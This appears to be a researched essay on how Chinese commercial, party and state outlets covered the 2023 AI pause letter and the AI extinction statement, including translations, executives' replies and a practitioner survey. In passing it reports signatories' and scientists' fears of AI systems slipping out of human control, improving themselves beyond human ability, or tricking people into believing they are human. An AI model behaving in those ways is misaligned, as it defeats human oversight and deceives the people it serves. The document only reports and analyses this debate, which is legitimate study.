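# Chinese domestic coverage of the 2023 AI pause letter and the AI extinction statement

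## The two texts, the Chinese press and official language on AI risk before 2023

In the spring of 2023, two short public texts led newspapers around the world to cover the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (the pause letter) is an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that works on the risks of powerful technologies. *Statement on AI Risk* (the extinction statement) is a single sentence that the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, released on 30 May. Scientists working in China signed both. Chinese media also reported both, within a press system controlled by the Communist Party and at a time when the party leadership was beginning to say more about AI. What readers in China learned about the texts depended on the kind of outlet they read, and the political meaning of that coverage depends on what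 officials had already said on record.

### What the signatories asked for

The pause letter is dated 22 March 2023 and reached the news on 29 March, when Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Akhil (2023), in *Future of Life Institute Newsletter*, gave a total of over 30,000 on 31 March, but the institute's own copy of the letter from 5 May shows only 27,565. The number of signatures in a news report is therefore a poor guide to when its writer saw the letter.

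The signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop immediately, for at least six months, the training of systems "more powerful than GPT-4", the model that OpenAI had released earlier that month. Training is the stage in which a developer builds a model from data, so products already on the market could stay in use. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors. If laboratories could not arrange that quickly, governments should "step in and institute a moratorium". During the pause, laboratories and independent experts should write shared safety protocols, with outside auditors to check them. The signatories added that they did not want a halt to AI development in general, only a step back from a race towards ever larger and less predictable models. They also called on policymakers to introduce new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing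 power, watermarks, liability for harm and public funding for safety research.

The letter names no country, and on its face its request applies to a laboratory in Beijing as much as to one in San Francisco. But because it set the limit at GPT-4, a developer whose best model was weaker could have trained up to that level without breaching the pause. The burden would have fallen first on whichever developers were ahead, which might affect how the letter looked from China.

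The pause letter poses four questions before making its request. Should people let machines flood their information channels with propaganda and untruth? Should they automate away all jobs, including the fulfilling ones? Should they develop nonhuman minds that might one day outnumber and replace them? Should they risk "loss of control of our civilization"? A newspaper reader in 2023 could already picture the first two harms. The other two questions lead to loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. An editor could therefore report the letter accurately and still make it a story about fake news and employment, so it matters which questions a Chinese article repeated. Other passages may have been awkward to print in China regardless of the editor's view of AI. The signatories objected to leaving decisions on the four questions to "unelected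 tech leaders", and they expected AI to disrupt democracy in particular.

The extinction statement is a single 22-word sentence with none of this apparatus. It says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside other dangers to whole societies such as pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety explained that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that it wanted to open up discussion and show how many experts shared the concern. The centre's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) went further than the statement. Its headline put the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War", whereas the signatories had compared priorities and had not estimated the risk's size or likelihood. In the same release, Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, called for as much international effort as the world had spent on nuclear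 risk. The signatories had not endorsed that by signing, but a journalist working from the release could easily have conflated it with the statement.

The pause letter called for a specific act, with a threshold, a minimum length and a fallback, while the extinction statement only ranked a risk. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic could sign the statement, although the pause would have stopped work in their own laboratories. A newspaper could cover the statement respectfully without committing itself to any policy, but the letter raised the question of whether Chinese laboratories should comply. A Chinese commentator could dismiss a six-month pause as unworkable, or as a manoeuvre by competitors, without denying the danger.

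### Who controls the outlets and who reads them

State Media Monitor's *China*, an entry in a database of state-run media, covers 17 active organisations and traces control of all of them to the Chinese Communist Party. None has an independent board, a statutory charter of editorial autonomy or an outside oversight body. The outlets differ in which level of the party runs them and in the readers they address.

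| Kind of outlet | Examples | Who controls it | Main readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central state media | *People's Daily*, the news agency Xinhua, China Central Television | Central party bodies, above all the Central Publicity Department (the party's propaganda department) | Officials and the general public across China |
| Party newspapers | Shanghai's *Wenhui Bao* | A party committee below the centre, often through a press group | Chinese readers, mainly in the city or province |
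| Outward-facing media | *China Daily* | The party's Central Committee, through the Central Publicity Department | Foreigners, in China and abroad |
| Commercial media | Technology sites, public accounts on the messaging app WeChat | Private or state owners, under party supervision | Consumers, investors and people in the industry |

Among Chinese media, central state outlets are the strongest evidence of what the party centre accepts. *People's Daily* is the party's news organ, directly under the Central Committee, according to State Media Monitor's *People's Daily*. The nationalist tabloid *Global Times* belongs to the same press. Xinhua's official task is to release authoritative party and government news. Funding is a poor way to distinguish these outlets from commercial ones, because direct state funding made up only 28.6 per cent of Xinhua's current-year income in 2023, and People.cn,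 the digital arm of *People's Daily*, is listed on the Shanghai Stock Exchange. Commercial media, by contrast, depend on readers and advertisers, so they have a reason to cover whatever the technology world is discussing.

However, they do not choose freely. NewsMuseum's *179*, a Portuguese museum's text on press freedom in China, describes daily lists in which the Propaganda Department tells the media which topics to stress and which to avoid. The text includes no list on AI from 2023. If the lists are that regular, an article might be missing because of an order, an editor's indifference or a later deletion, and a researcher could not tell which by searching surviving pages.

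*China Daily* is as close to the party centre as almost any paper. It is an institution directly under the Central Committee, according to State Media Monitor's *China Daily*. Its English articles are weak evidence about domestic coverage because they are written for foreigners. ChinaFile's *China Daily* lists its readers as diplomats, staff of international organisations and multinational companies, foreign journalists and tourists. A chapter on the media from the Hoover Institution, a research institute at Stanford University, places the paper among the foreign-facing propaganda publications that Beijing launched or revived as the Cultural Revolution ended. Lingua Sinica (2026), a publication on Chinese media, describes communication with foreign audiences as a separate, coordinated system that now includes centres under local and regional propaganda offices.

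An English article on the pause letter shows what officials were content for foreigners to read. It does not show that readers in China could find the same report in Chinese, and official news does differ between the two languages. DigiChina's *Translation* (2018), from a Stanford project that translates Chinese technology policy, notes that official media gave considerably less detail in English than in Chinese about the Communist Party leadership's 2018 meeting on AI. A Chinese article in a party newspaper is direct evidence of what domestic readers could see, because editors who answer to a party committee published it for them. English articles still have some value, because the Central Publicity Department manages *China Daily* and leads the domestic broadcasters. A report in the paper therefore suggests at least that the department had not banned the subject altogether.

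Hong Kong's press falls outside domestic coverage for a similar reason. State Media Monitor lists the Hong Kong-listed broadcaster Phoenix TV under "beyond the mainland", and Hong Kong publishers work under the territory's own laws, mainly for readers there and overseas. The *South China Morning Post*, an English-language daily, follows mainland scientists and officials closely. It can be a good source for what they said or what a mainland paper printed, but its coverage is not evidence that the news reached mainland readers, even though Alibaba, a mainland company, owns it.

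### Official statements on AI risk before March 2023

Chinese officials had spoken of AI risk well before the pause letter, but their statements varied widely in authority. A leadership signal is a published statement on AI risk by party general secretary Xi Jinping or a top party body. The definition excludes ministry rules and expert opinions because lower officials and editors look to the leadership's published words for guidance, while ministries and scientists may hold views that the leadership has never adopted.

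The clearest such signal came on 31 October 2018, when the Politburo, the party's top decision-making body of some two dozen people, held a study session on AI. At these sessions, a specialist lectures the members and Xi then speaks. The scholar Yiyi Lu, quoted by DigiChina, says their purposes include sending signals to lower officials and building consensus among leaders. *At the 20th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* (2025), a translation with commentary from CSIS, a Washington research institute, also treats the sessions as a possible sign of what senior leaders consider important. Gao Wen, a computer scientist at Peking University, gave the 2018 lecture, and Xinhua published an account of Xi's remarks the same day.

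Most of that account concerns growth and competition. Xi described AI as a means for China to gain the initiative in global technology and wanted its core technologies "firmly grasped in our own hands". Risk comes late, in a passage on public welfare and administration that also urges the use of AI in public security. Xi called for more work to analyze and prevent potential risks, to protect the people's interests and national security, and to ensure that AI is "secure, reliable, and controllable". He also asked for research on legal, ethical and social issues. *Advance AI to spur economy, Xi urges* (Cao, 2018), the English-language report in *China Daily*, opened with AI as a new driving force for growth.

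How much that risk sentence meant is open to dispute, partly because its terms are ambiguous. The Chinese phrase, which DigiChina's *Forum* gives as 安全、可靠、可控, begins with *anquan*, a word for both safety and security. The last term, "controllable", is also ambiguous, since officials also use it in a set phrase about independence from foreign technology. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing*, reads the leaders' wording as a concern with national security and sovereign control over AI rather than the technical safety of the systems. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, an organisation that works on AI safety in China, cite the same phrase in the DigiChina forum as evidence that Chinese leaders had mentioned AI safety before. The surrounding text favours Sheehan's reading, because so much of it is about technological self-reliance and state capacity, although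 the request for ethical research leaves some room for the broader reading. Under either reading, Xi did not mention extinction or a machine that escapes its operators.

The Politburo did not hold another study session on AI until April 2025, according to *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. An editor looking for the leadership's view of AI risk in March 2023 therefore had little to draw on beyond a general sentence more than four years old. The leadership made statements on the subject in April and May 2023, one of them on the day of the extinction statement, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *AI in China* (2023).

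A lower-level advisory committee used more explicit language. The office in charge of the national AI development plan had set up this committee of AI governance experts, which advised the Ministry of Science and Technology. In June 2019 the committee published eight principles, including that AI should be "secure and controllable" (National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Governance Specialist Committee, *新一代人工智能治理原则*, 2024 reprint). *New principles in place for future AI growth* (Zhang, 2019) presented them to *China Daily* readers as a framework for scientists and lawmakers.

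The committee's "Ethical Norms" followed on 25 September 2021, and China's Ministry of Science and Technology posted them a day later as *《新一代人工智能伦理规范》发布* (2021). Under Article 3, people keep full power to decide for themselves. They may refuse an AI service, and may leave an interaction or halt a system at any time. Everyone involved must "ensure that AI is always under human control", in CSET's translation, *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021). This comes close to the fourth question of the pause letter, but the committee assumed that a person who decides to stop a system will be able to do so. The letter's signatories doubted this, and wrote of systems that not even their creators could reliably control.

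Article 3 also includes an instruction not to understate or exaggerate ethical risks. A Chinese editor could have used it to justify either printing or omitting a warning about extinction. In an interview in Schwarzman College's *薛澜*, Xue Lan, the committee's chair, gave a practical motive for the norms. If developers ignore small problems, he said, these may accumulate until the whole of society turns against a technology and its development stalls. He was concerned about a loss of public consent, which is a different danger from those in the 2023 texts.

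The norms had little force. The committee interprets them and guides their use. Ministries, companies and universities may draw up more detailed rules based on them but are not required to. CSET points out that the text specifies no enforcement or punishment. Sheehan calls it soft law from a single ministry, which did not necessarily represent the views of the party leadership. Xi personally backed nearly the same wording on human control only in October 2023, after the pause letter and the extinction statement had appeared.

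China had binding rules by then, but they dealt with other matters. In the year after the norms, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, issued regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. The deepfake regulation took effect on 10 January 2023. Both required safety or security assessments. According to Sheehan, these were meant to stop the spread of politically sensitive content and content that infringed citizens' economic or social rights.

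Scientists gave the bluntest warnings of the period. Gao Wen, who had lectured the Politburo in 2018, co-wrote a 2021 paper on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most mental tasks. Sheehan quotes its argument that if such a system improved itself beyond human ability, the "default result will inevitably be catastrophic" without sufficient countermeasures. *Artificial Intelligence Ethics Supervision in China* (Liu, Yang and Gao, 2021) recommended relatively ample room for public speech so that all interested parties could discuss AI safety. These papers show that a scientist whom the leadership had consulted could publish such views in China two years before the pause letter. Neither paper is a signal of the leadership's own views, despite Gao Wen's access to the Politburo.

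## How commercial media and technology companies received the pause letter

Readers in China could learn of the pause letter on the day it became international news. *Elon Musk Signs Open Letter Urging AI Labs to Pump the Brakes* (Perrigo, 2023) appeared in the American magazine *Time* at 12:01 on 29 March, Beijing time. ChainCatcher, a Chinese cryptocurrency site, ran a news flash, *Elon Musk and a thousand other tech leaders issue an open letter* (2023), stamped 13:18 that day, little more than an hour later if the stamp is in Beijing time. Wenxuecity, a Chinese-language site for readers overseas, reposted a long article, apparently from a mainland technology outlet, with most of the letter in translation. It did so while the date in the United States was still 28 March, so probably no later than mid-afternoon on 29 March in Beijing. Chuangtoutiao, a site for start-up companies, had a full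 translation by 10:21 the next morning.

This speed suggests that commercial editors treated the letter as ordinary technology news and saw no need to wait for official guidance. It is harder to establish how widely they covered it. Several of the WeChat articles from that week survive only as copies on the aggregator Redian News, some with most of the text missing. The surviving articles show what a reader in China could have found, but not how many outlets carried the letter or later deleted it.

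### Headlines and framing

The WeChat headlines were alarmed and featured Musk prominently. Redian News' *别让GPT-4再进化!马斯克带头签署千人联名信,紧急呼吁AI实验室立即暂停研究* begins "Don't let GPT-4 evolve any further!" and describes Musk as leading a thousand people in an urgent appeal to laboratories to halt research. Another WeChat article's editor wrote that GPT-4 was "too dangerous" and that all AI laboratories "must" stop research immediately. DPOHUB, an account apparently aimed at data-protection lawyers, put the word "Danger!" above its translation, next to an offer of a membership coupon. Chuangtoutiao's version first appeared under the title "Musk's open letter (full text)". Judging by the list of names, Musk did not lead the appeal. He comes third in DPOHUB's copy, after the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

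These headlines also exaggerated the request, since the signatories had not asked for an end to research or the withdrawal of GPT-4. Anyone who read only the headline would have thought the letter was attacking an existing product, and some of the later criticism of the letter was a defence of GPT-4.

The article on Wenxuecity mixed warning, celebrity news and product gossip. Its writer called the signatories *dalao*, slang for big shots, and joked that the list contained too many of them. The article mentions that Yann LeCun, a winner of the Turing Award (computing's highest prize), had refused to sign because he disagreed with the premise, and that a signature in the name of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was probably fake. It quotes Altman as having said in an interview that AI could indeed kill people. The last part is a long list of features that might come with GPT-5, the kind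 of model the signatories wanted to delay, under a heading about internet users who could hardly wait for it.

None of these articles treats the letter as a move in business competition. In the comments below the Wenxuecity copy, several readers guessed that Musk wanted six months for his own AI team to catch up, but the site's readers are mostly overseas, so their comments are weak evidence of opinion in China. On 3 April, the Hong Kong site of the brokerage uSMART Securities carried a Chinese-language report, *馬斯克等千人聯名呼籲暫停研發更強大的AI,人工智能專家:一些說法“精神錯亂”*, which came closer to the subject by noting that the Musk Foundation was the main funder of the Future of Life Institute. But most of the report covers objections to the letter from researchers whose work the signatories had cited. Critics accused the institute of putting imagined doomsdays ahead of present harms such as racist and sexist bias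 in software.

### The politically awkward passages in translation

The letter's question about "propaganda and untruth" might have worried a Chinese editor as much as its lines on unelected technology leaders and on democracy. The table compares these three passages in five Chinese translations, including a bilingual version dated 21 April on the programmers' site CSDN. The last column covers a sentence with no political content.

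| Translation | "propaganda and untruth" | "unelected tech leaders" | "(especially to democracy)" | "stepping back from the dangerous race" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wenxuecity | Kept, as "propaganda and lies" | Kept and strengthened | Missing, with the whole list item | Meaning reversed |
| Chuangtoutiao | Kept, as "propaganda and lies" | Kept | Missing in Chinese, present in the English below | Meaning reversed |
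| DPOHUB | Kept | Kept | Missing | Meaning roughly kept |
| WeChat article, "too dangerous" | Kept, as "propaganda and lies" | Sentence does not survive | Kept, but "disruptions" became "changes" | Sentence does not survive |
| CSDN | Kept, as "propaganda and lies" | Kept | Breaks off before "democracy" | No Chinese on the surviving page |

All five translators rendered "propaganda" as *xuanchuan* (宣传), the standard equivalent. The Chinese word is milder than the English one. It can also mean "publicity", and it is in the Chinese name of the Central Publicity Department. The standard translation therefore softened the phrase, whether or not the translators intended it.

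Every version that keeps the sentence about unelected technology leaders also keeps the word "unelected." The Wenxuecity version is even blunter than the original: no unelected technology leader has the right to make so important a decision. Editors may have felt safe keeping the line because it criticizes company bosses and, in this context, American ones.

The translations handled the reference to democracy much less faithfully, possibly for political reasons. The phrase is easy to translate, and Cofacts' *暫停巨型 AI 實驗*, an entry on a Taiwanese fact-checking site, includes it in a traditional-character version. But the mainland versions do not prove censorship. Chuangtoutiao printed the English original, including the missing words, under its translation, which someone trying to hide them would be unlikely to do. Its Chinese text also matches DPOHUB's almost word for word in places, so a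 single translator or translation program may be responsible for both omissions. The Wenxuecity translation leaves out a second item from the same list, on tracking powerful systems and large pools of computing power, which has no obvious political sensitivity.

The CSDN page is the most suspicious case, because the Chinese sentence ends with a full stop after "especially", where "democracy" should follow. Either a translation program that filters certain words or a copying error could have caused this. Several other paragraphs on the page have no Chinese at all, and nothing on the page shows the cause. One WeChat article included the phrase about democracy, so there was probably no general ban on it. Its translator used a milder word than "disruptions" and turned "well-resourced institutions" into "senior" ones, but both changes may be due to carelessness.

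The error that most distorted the letter's meaning was a mistranslation, not a political change. The letter called on developers to step back from the race to larger, unpredictable models. In the Wenxuecity version, they should step back from the race and turn towards such models. In Chuangtoutiao's, they should step back in order to advance towards them. Both translators seem to have attached the English word "to" to the wrong part of the sentence. Chuangtoutiao's text also renders "intelligence" with a word for the kind that spies collect, and the "training" of a model with the word for training staff, which suggests machine translation.

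### Zhou Hongyi's reply and the other companies

Zhou Hongyi, founder and chairman of the cybersecurity company 360 Security Technology, responded to the letter on 30 March on the Chinese microblogging platform Weibo. He wrote that although he worked in security himself, he believed "the greatest risk to security is the lack of development" (translated in *AI development ‘should not stop’, as new industrial revolution could emerge*, Global Times, 2023). According to Liu (2023), in *China Daily*'s *360 Security Group founders says it's too early to worry about risks*, Zhou argued that models of the kind the letter addressed would start a new industrial revolution and make countries more productive and competitive. He also said that Chinese companies were still two years behind GPT-4, so it was too early for them to worry about the risks.

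Jiang's *Qihoo 360 founder says call by tech experts for pause in AI*, in the *South China Morning Post*, reported a much darker prediction from the same post. Zhou expected the versions from GPT-6 to GPT-8 to develop consciousness and even evolve into a new species, and he added that nobody had a definitive answer to the resulting security problems. Neither state outlet included the prediction, and *Global Times* kept only a vague remark about something beyond human imagination. Their English reports therefore presented Zhou as a confident industrialist and did not show, as his Weibo post did, that he shared some of the signatories' fears but drew the opposite conclusion.

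Zhou's argument is stronger as a statement of business strategy than as an answer to the letter. A company two years behind GPT-4 was well below the letter's limit, and Zhou himself wrote that a moratorium would not hinder China from developing its own models. By his own estimate, six months without progress by the leading developers could have closed as much as a quarter of the gap. He objected to worrying early, but the signatories wanted the safety work done before stronger systems existed. If conscious machines were only two to four model generations away, that was a reason to begin the work at once.

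Zhou's best-known line also depends on the double meaning of *anquan* (safety or security), presumably the word he used. The signatories were concerned with the safety of AI systems, while Zhou was concerned with the security of a country that falls behind. Both dangers can exist at once, and the risk of falling behind does not make the systems any safer.

Zhou also had a commercial interest. According to *Global Times*, 360 was among the companies that had already shown work on their own models. In Jiemian's *360 releases Smart Brain*, a report on its later product launch, Zhou claimed that Chinese models had caught up with GPT-3.5 in many respects and were approaching GPT-4 far faster than expected. If he was right, the two-year margin that had made it "too early to worry" was already shrinking. A year after the letter, he no longer thought it too early to worry, though his statements did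 not amount to support for a pause. In March 2024 he planned to propose that the state regulate AI security and described the speed of development as unimaginable, according to an interview that 360 posted on its own forum.

Other executives spoke on the same day as Zhou, at the Boao Forum for Asia, an annual conference in Hainan. China Daily (2023) reported that leading Chinese technology companies did not want a pause or slowdown. Du Lan, a senior vice-president of the speech-technology company iFlytek, made the clearest statement, saying that "once tech advances, there is no way to stop or reverse it". She also called for AI that is "safe, controllable and benefits human beings", wording close to the official formula of 2018. Shen Dou, an executive vice-president of the search company Baidu, said that Chinese companies should act as soon as possible and not think too much. He may have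 been giving general advice to business rather than replying to the signatories. Baidu had launched its chatbot, Ernie Bot, that month.

Academics made similar arguments. At Boao, the economist Justin Yifu Lin of Peking University urged people to embrace technological change, which he said might leave fewer jobs but would give them more chances to enjoy life. Jin Xianmin, a quantum communication researcher at Shanghai Jiaotong University, told *Global Times* that nobody should call for a halt to technological progress. *China Daily* ran an editorial four days later headed *Press pause to ensure AI benefits humanity*, rather than simply adopting the companies' line.

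The signatories had anticipated Du's claim that technology cannot be stopped. They wrote that society had paused other technologies with potentially catastrophic effects. A footnote, which DPOHUB reproduced, lists human cloning, changes to the human germline, eugenics and gain-of-function research, which gives microbes new abilities. These examples disprove the claim that no technology can be stopped, but they are less convincing as precedents for large language models, which more companies were building and expected to make money from soon.

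What companies did in April was consistent with what their executives had said. Fortune (2023) reported on 11 April that the AI company SenseTime had demonstrated a chatbot and image generators, and that several other Chinese firms had announced rivals to ChatGPT in recent weeks. SenseTime's chief executive, Xu Li, promised "a supermarket of A.I. big models". The launches show little appetite for waiting, though they did not defy the letter. Pony Ma, the head of Tencent, did complain that many companies were rushing too much, but his objection was commercial and had nothing to do with loss of control. He thought they were trying to boost their share prices, Deng and Jiang reported in the *South China Morning Post*.

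### What practitioners thought

Executives may not have spoken for their own engineers. Two research centres run by the signatory Zeng Yi, a scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, put the pause to 566 people across China in an anonymous online questionnaire that closed on 4 April. The results, in CLAI and CAIEG's *Voices from China on “Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), were split almost evenly:

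| Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Support a pause of at least six months above GPT-4 | 27.39% |
| Support a six-month pause on all research into large models | 5.65% |
| Oppose a pause | 30.57% |
| Do not think that a pause would be effective | 29.51% |

Among respondents who worked on large models, more than 24 per cent backed the pause on models more powerful than GPT-4, while 45.71 per cent opposed it, the highest share of any group. But 81.43 per cent of them wanted a compulsory ethics, safety and governance framework for every large model used in services to society, compared with 90.81 per cent of all respondents. Like Du Lan, many of them preferred safeguards without a halt. Opponents of the pause wrote that the benefits outweighed the drawbacks, or that nobody could really stop development. Some dismissed the call as "just a show". Others thought large models were overrated,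 so the fears were pointless.

The survey is suggestive at best, because participants chose to take part, a team led by a signatory ran it, and the write-up contains errors. The write-up gives 45.71 per cent once as the share of practitioners who opposed the pause and once as the share of opponents who were practitioners. It also attributes one opinion to 0.15 per cent of participants, which is less than one person. The team had a motive to find more support for a pause, yet it reported that only a third of respondents wanted one of any kind. The most useful finding is that a substantial minority of people who build such models supported a pause, whereas no executive quoted at Boao did.

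### The argument from self-awareness

In early April *National Business Daily*, a Chinese financial newspaper, asked several academics about the letter. According to an English-language summary by one of the article's readers, they discounted the danger. They argued that GPT-4 only does what people tell it to do and is nowhere near self-awareness, which they considered the threshold that matters. One compared human intelligence to the speed of light, as a limit no computing machine could pass. On 18 April EqualOcean, a Chinese business site, published a similar argument in English. In *What Should We Really Worry About Facing Large AI Models?*, Zhang (2023) wrote that language models cannot be self-aware because they only generate probable text from patterns in their training data.

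The pause letter contains no claim about self-awareness. Its signatories worried that developers could not "understand, predict, or reliably control" their systems, which can be true of systems that have no awareness. Two of the letter's four questions apply even to a program that only follows instructions, because someone can instruct it to fill the internet with propaganda and an employer can use it to take over a worker's tasks. Zhang himself feared that a few large companies would concentrate power, damage the supply of reliable information and waste energy with models that he considered incapable of awareness.

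The academics did disagree with the signatories about control. If GPT-4 reliably does what it is told, the letter overstated the problem with existing systems. The signatories could accept much of this and still defend their proposal, which concerned only stronger systems. The remaining disagreement is about whether one model's good behaviour is evidence about the next. In the interview that the Wenxuecity article quoted on the first day, Altman had admitted that OpenAI's researchers did not know why their models had begun to reason. If a model's abilities surprise its developers, they have little basis for confidence about its successor.

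The comparison with the speed of light is harder to assess, because the summary gives no argument for it. Computers have passed human ability in narrow fields. Scientific American cites AlphaZero, a Google program that taught itself chess in nine hours and surpassed every human player. The academic may have meant general intelligence, which could conceivably have a limit at the human level. Such a limit would address the fear that machines will outsmart people, but not the fear that they will outnumber and replace them, since a company can run many copies of a program that is as capable as a person.

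Statements by individual signatories suggest how they would have answered their Chinese critics. In *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*, Bengio said he was troubled by systems that can trick a person into believing they are human. This concern is about a system's behavior, regardless of whether it experiences anything. He also said he signed because of an unexpected acceleration, which counts against Zhou's view that worry could wait. Cai, a Chinese signatory, made the point about time more sharply, estimating in the South China Morning Post's *Several Chinese AI experts back call by Musk and others* that people had only "a couple of years". He added that they could not simply pray for a smarter AI to keep its compassion for them.

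The signatories had a weaker answer to the objection that a pause was impractical. Zhang wrote that the industry would never agree to one. The signatories wanted governments to impose a pause in that case, but they did not explain how officials in one country could check what laboratories in another were training. Some supporters did not expect much from the six months. In an interview with 沈 (2023) for *Wenhui Bao*, Zeng Yi said a six-month pause was worth trying but admitted that it would not be enough.

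## How state and party media judged the pause letter

Unlike the technology companies, state and party outlets had no large models to protect, so their coverage of the pause letter is better evidence of which views officials tolerated in print. They first ran plain news reports, then opinion pieces in April. In mid-May, Shanghai's *Wenhui Bao* gave the subject a full page.

### News reports

On 29 March, CGTN, the English-language international service of China Central Television, published *Experts call to pause training AI models more powerful than GPT-4* (2023), a short report based on Reuters that offers no opinion. It covers the request for a six-month pause and the signatories' condition that powerful systems should wait until people are confident of their effects. It gives the signatories' warning about disruption "especially to democracy" only as "economic and political disruptions",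 though Reuters may already have shortened it. The report names Musk, Bengio, Russell and Emad Mostaque, then head of Stability AI, but nobody from China.

CGTN's *AI experts disown Musk-backed GPT pause campaign citing their research* (2023) carried a second Reuters story on 2 April, about researchers who objected to how the signatories had cited their work. This report is far more critical of the letter, but the criticism comes from the researchers, and CGTN added no view of its own. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethical scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, said it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. This is a weakness in the proposal, because the signatories gave no measure of power and a laboratory may not know how capable a model is until it has finished training it. Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut argued that AI could worsen threats such as nuclear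 war without reaching human-level intelligence. She was criticising the letter's priorities, but her point also counts against the Chinese academics who dismissed the danger because GPT-4 was not self-aware.

CGTN also printed defences of the letter. Dan Hendrycks, whose work the signatories had also cited, thought it sensible to consider unlikely events with devastating consequences. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, denied that Musk had helped draft the letter or that the campaign was meant to take away OpenAI's commercial lead, so readers learned of the suspected business motive mainly from his denial.

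*China Daily*'s news reports favoured the companies. Neither Liu's article on Zhou Hongyi nor the paper's report on how technology firms reacted quotes a supporter of the pause. The report on the firms apparently also ran on the World Internet Conference's pages. A copy on *China Daily*'s regional site, dated 7 April, ends with a description of the conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, and its founders. One founder, Alibaba, is among the companies the article lists as already working on a rival to ChatGPT.

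All of this coverage is in English. Searches in Chinese for articles on the letter published between 29 March and mid-May by Xinhua, *People's Daily*, China Central Television and *Guangming Daily*, a central party newspaper, found none. This is weak evidence that the four outlets ignored the letter, because the search index returned mostly English pages and any articles could have been deleted later. The English site of *Global Times* carried Zhou's reply, but the searches did not cover its Chinese edition.

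### Opinion in April

On 3 April, China Daily published the most complete endorsement of a pause, an unsigned article headlined *Press pause to ensure AI benefits humanity*. "It is time that a suspension button is pressed for giant AI systems," the paper wrote, calling this the only way to prevent high-tech systems from becoming uncontrollable. The signatories had not gone that far, since they also wanted new regulation.

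The author gives little argument for so strong a claim. The article mentions that more than 2,000 people had signed the Asilomar AI Principles, a set of 23 guidelines from 2017, and that more than 100 sets of principles and other documents had followed. The author could have argued from this that voluntary principles had not slowed anyone down, but instead moves on to a general warning about risks to human survival. The article also omits the signatories' fallback, a moratorium imposed by governments, and does not say who should impose a pause, in China or anywhere else.

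The article reads like an editorial, but it may not have been *China Daily*'s own opinion. The copy on its "Comment" page ends with "BEIJING NEWS", the name of a Chinese-language daily in the capital, so *China Daily* probably translated or adapted it from that paper. The wording supports this guess. According to the article, the signatories stressed the need for a "security agreement", but the letter's term is "safety protocols". The Chinese phrase *anquan xieyi* (安全协议) can mean either, and someone translating back into English could easily have picked the wrong one. No Chinese original has been traced, but if one exists, readers in China could have seen an outright endorsement of the pause within days of the letter's release.

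Another version of the article, in China Daily's "Opinion Line" column, runs below a photograph whose caption reports that leading Chinese technology companies would not like to see a pause. The caption repeats the first sentence of the paper's earlier news report word for word, so an editor probably reused the picture without thinking about how its caption clashed with the article. This is slight evidence that the paper was not following detailed instructions on the letter.

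On 7 April Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, a foreign-policy institute rather than a news outlet, published *专家呼吁暂停人工智能开发* (2023), or "Experts call for a pause in AI development". It is number 87 in a series that teaches readers the English vocabulary of current affairs. The compilers gave their only judgement in the opening paragraph, where they wrote that laws on AI might still be lacking, that it would be very hard to persuade the wider technology world to accept a pause, and that governments were unlikely to act quickly. They doubted that a pause would happen but neither endorsed nor rejected the idea, and they did not endorse regulation.

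The rest of the item consists of excerpts from foreign media, in English and Chinese, under six terms such as "pump the brakes" and "hiatus". The entry for "moratorium" includes the demand that governments step in if laboratories do not stop quickly. Another entry explains "capability overhang", the idea that a system may have skills its developers have not yet discovered. This is a better reason for caution than most of what the newspapers printed. The compilers translated the term as 能力过剩, roughly "surplus of ability", which loses the sense that the skills are hidden, but the excerpts below it make the meaning clear. They also quoted Lian Jye Su, an analyst at ABI Research, who considered the signatories' concerns legitimate but the premise of stopping beyond GPT-4 "ridiculous". The compilers seem to have treated the letter as ordinary world news, since the neighbouring items in the series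 cover China's annual political meetings and visits by European and Latin American leaders.

Gong (2023), in *Out-of-control AI Race Could Threaten Humanity*, was more sympathetic. This signed opinion piece appeared on 13 April in the English edition of *Science and Technology Daily*, the newspaper of the Ministry of Science and Technology. Gong wrote that the letter "isn't perfect, but the spirit in which it is written is correct". Gong did not identify the imperfections, but reported objections that the signatories concentrated on hypothetical long-term risks and that their letter was unlikely to affect AI research. Gong countered with harms that were already visible, such as biased answers, misinformation and students who cheat, and with a warning from the European police agency Europol about phishing and cybercrime.

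Gong's article amounts to support for slower development and for regulation, but it stops short of endorsing the six-month pause itself. Its most emphatic line, "That 'some point' is NOW", follows a quotation from OpenAI saying that at some point it might be important to have independent reviews before training future systems, and for the most advanced developers to limit the growth of computing power. The Future of Life Institute's letter quotes the same statement and gives the same answer. However, neither independent review nor slower growth in computing power requires a halt. Gong then quoted Gary Marcus of New York University, a signatory, on the need to slow down, and closed by asking for more attention to regulations and laws "before it's too late".

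It is unclear whose laws Gong had in mind. Every expert, company and institution in the article is foreign, and Gong did not mention the draft rules on generative AI that China's internet regulator had published two days earlier. Gong wrote that responsibility lay with "everyone on the planet", which presumably includes Chinese laboratories, but did not say whether they should slow down.

Gong's article and the one in *China Daily* may not be independent. Both authors wrote of "cutting-edge technology" that poses potential "risks to human survival", and neither phrase comes from the letter. Gong may have read the earlier article, or both authors may have drawn on the same Chinese source. The articles are therefore weaker evidence of a shared official view than two separate judgements would be.

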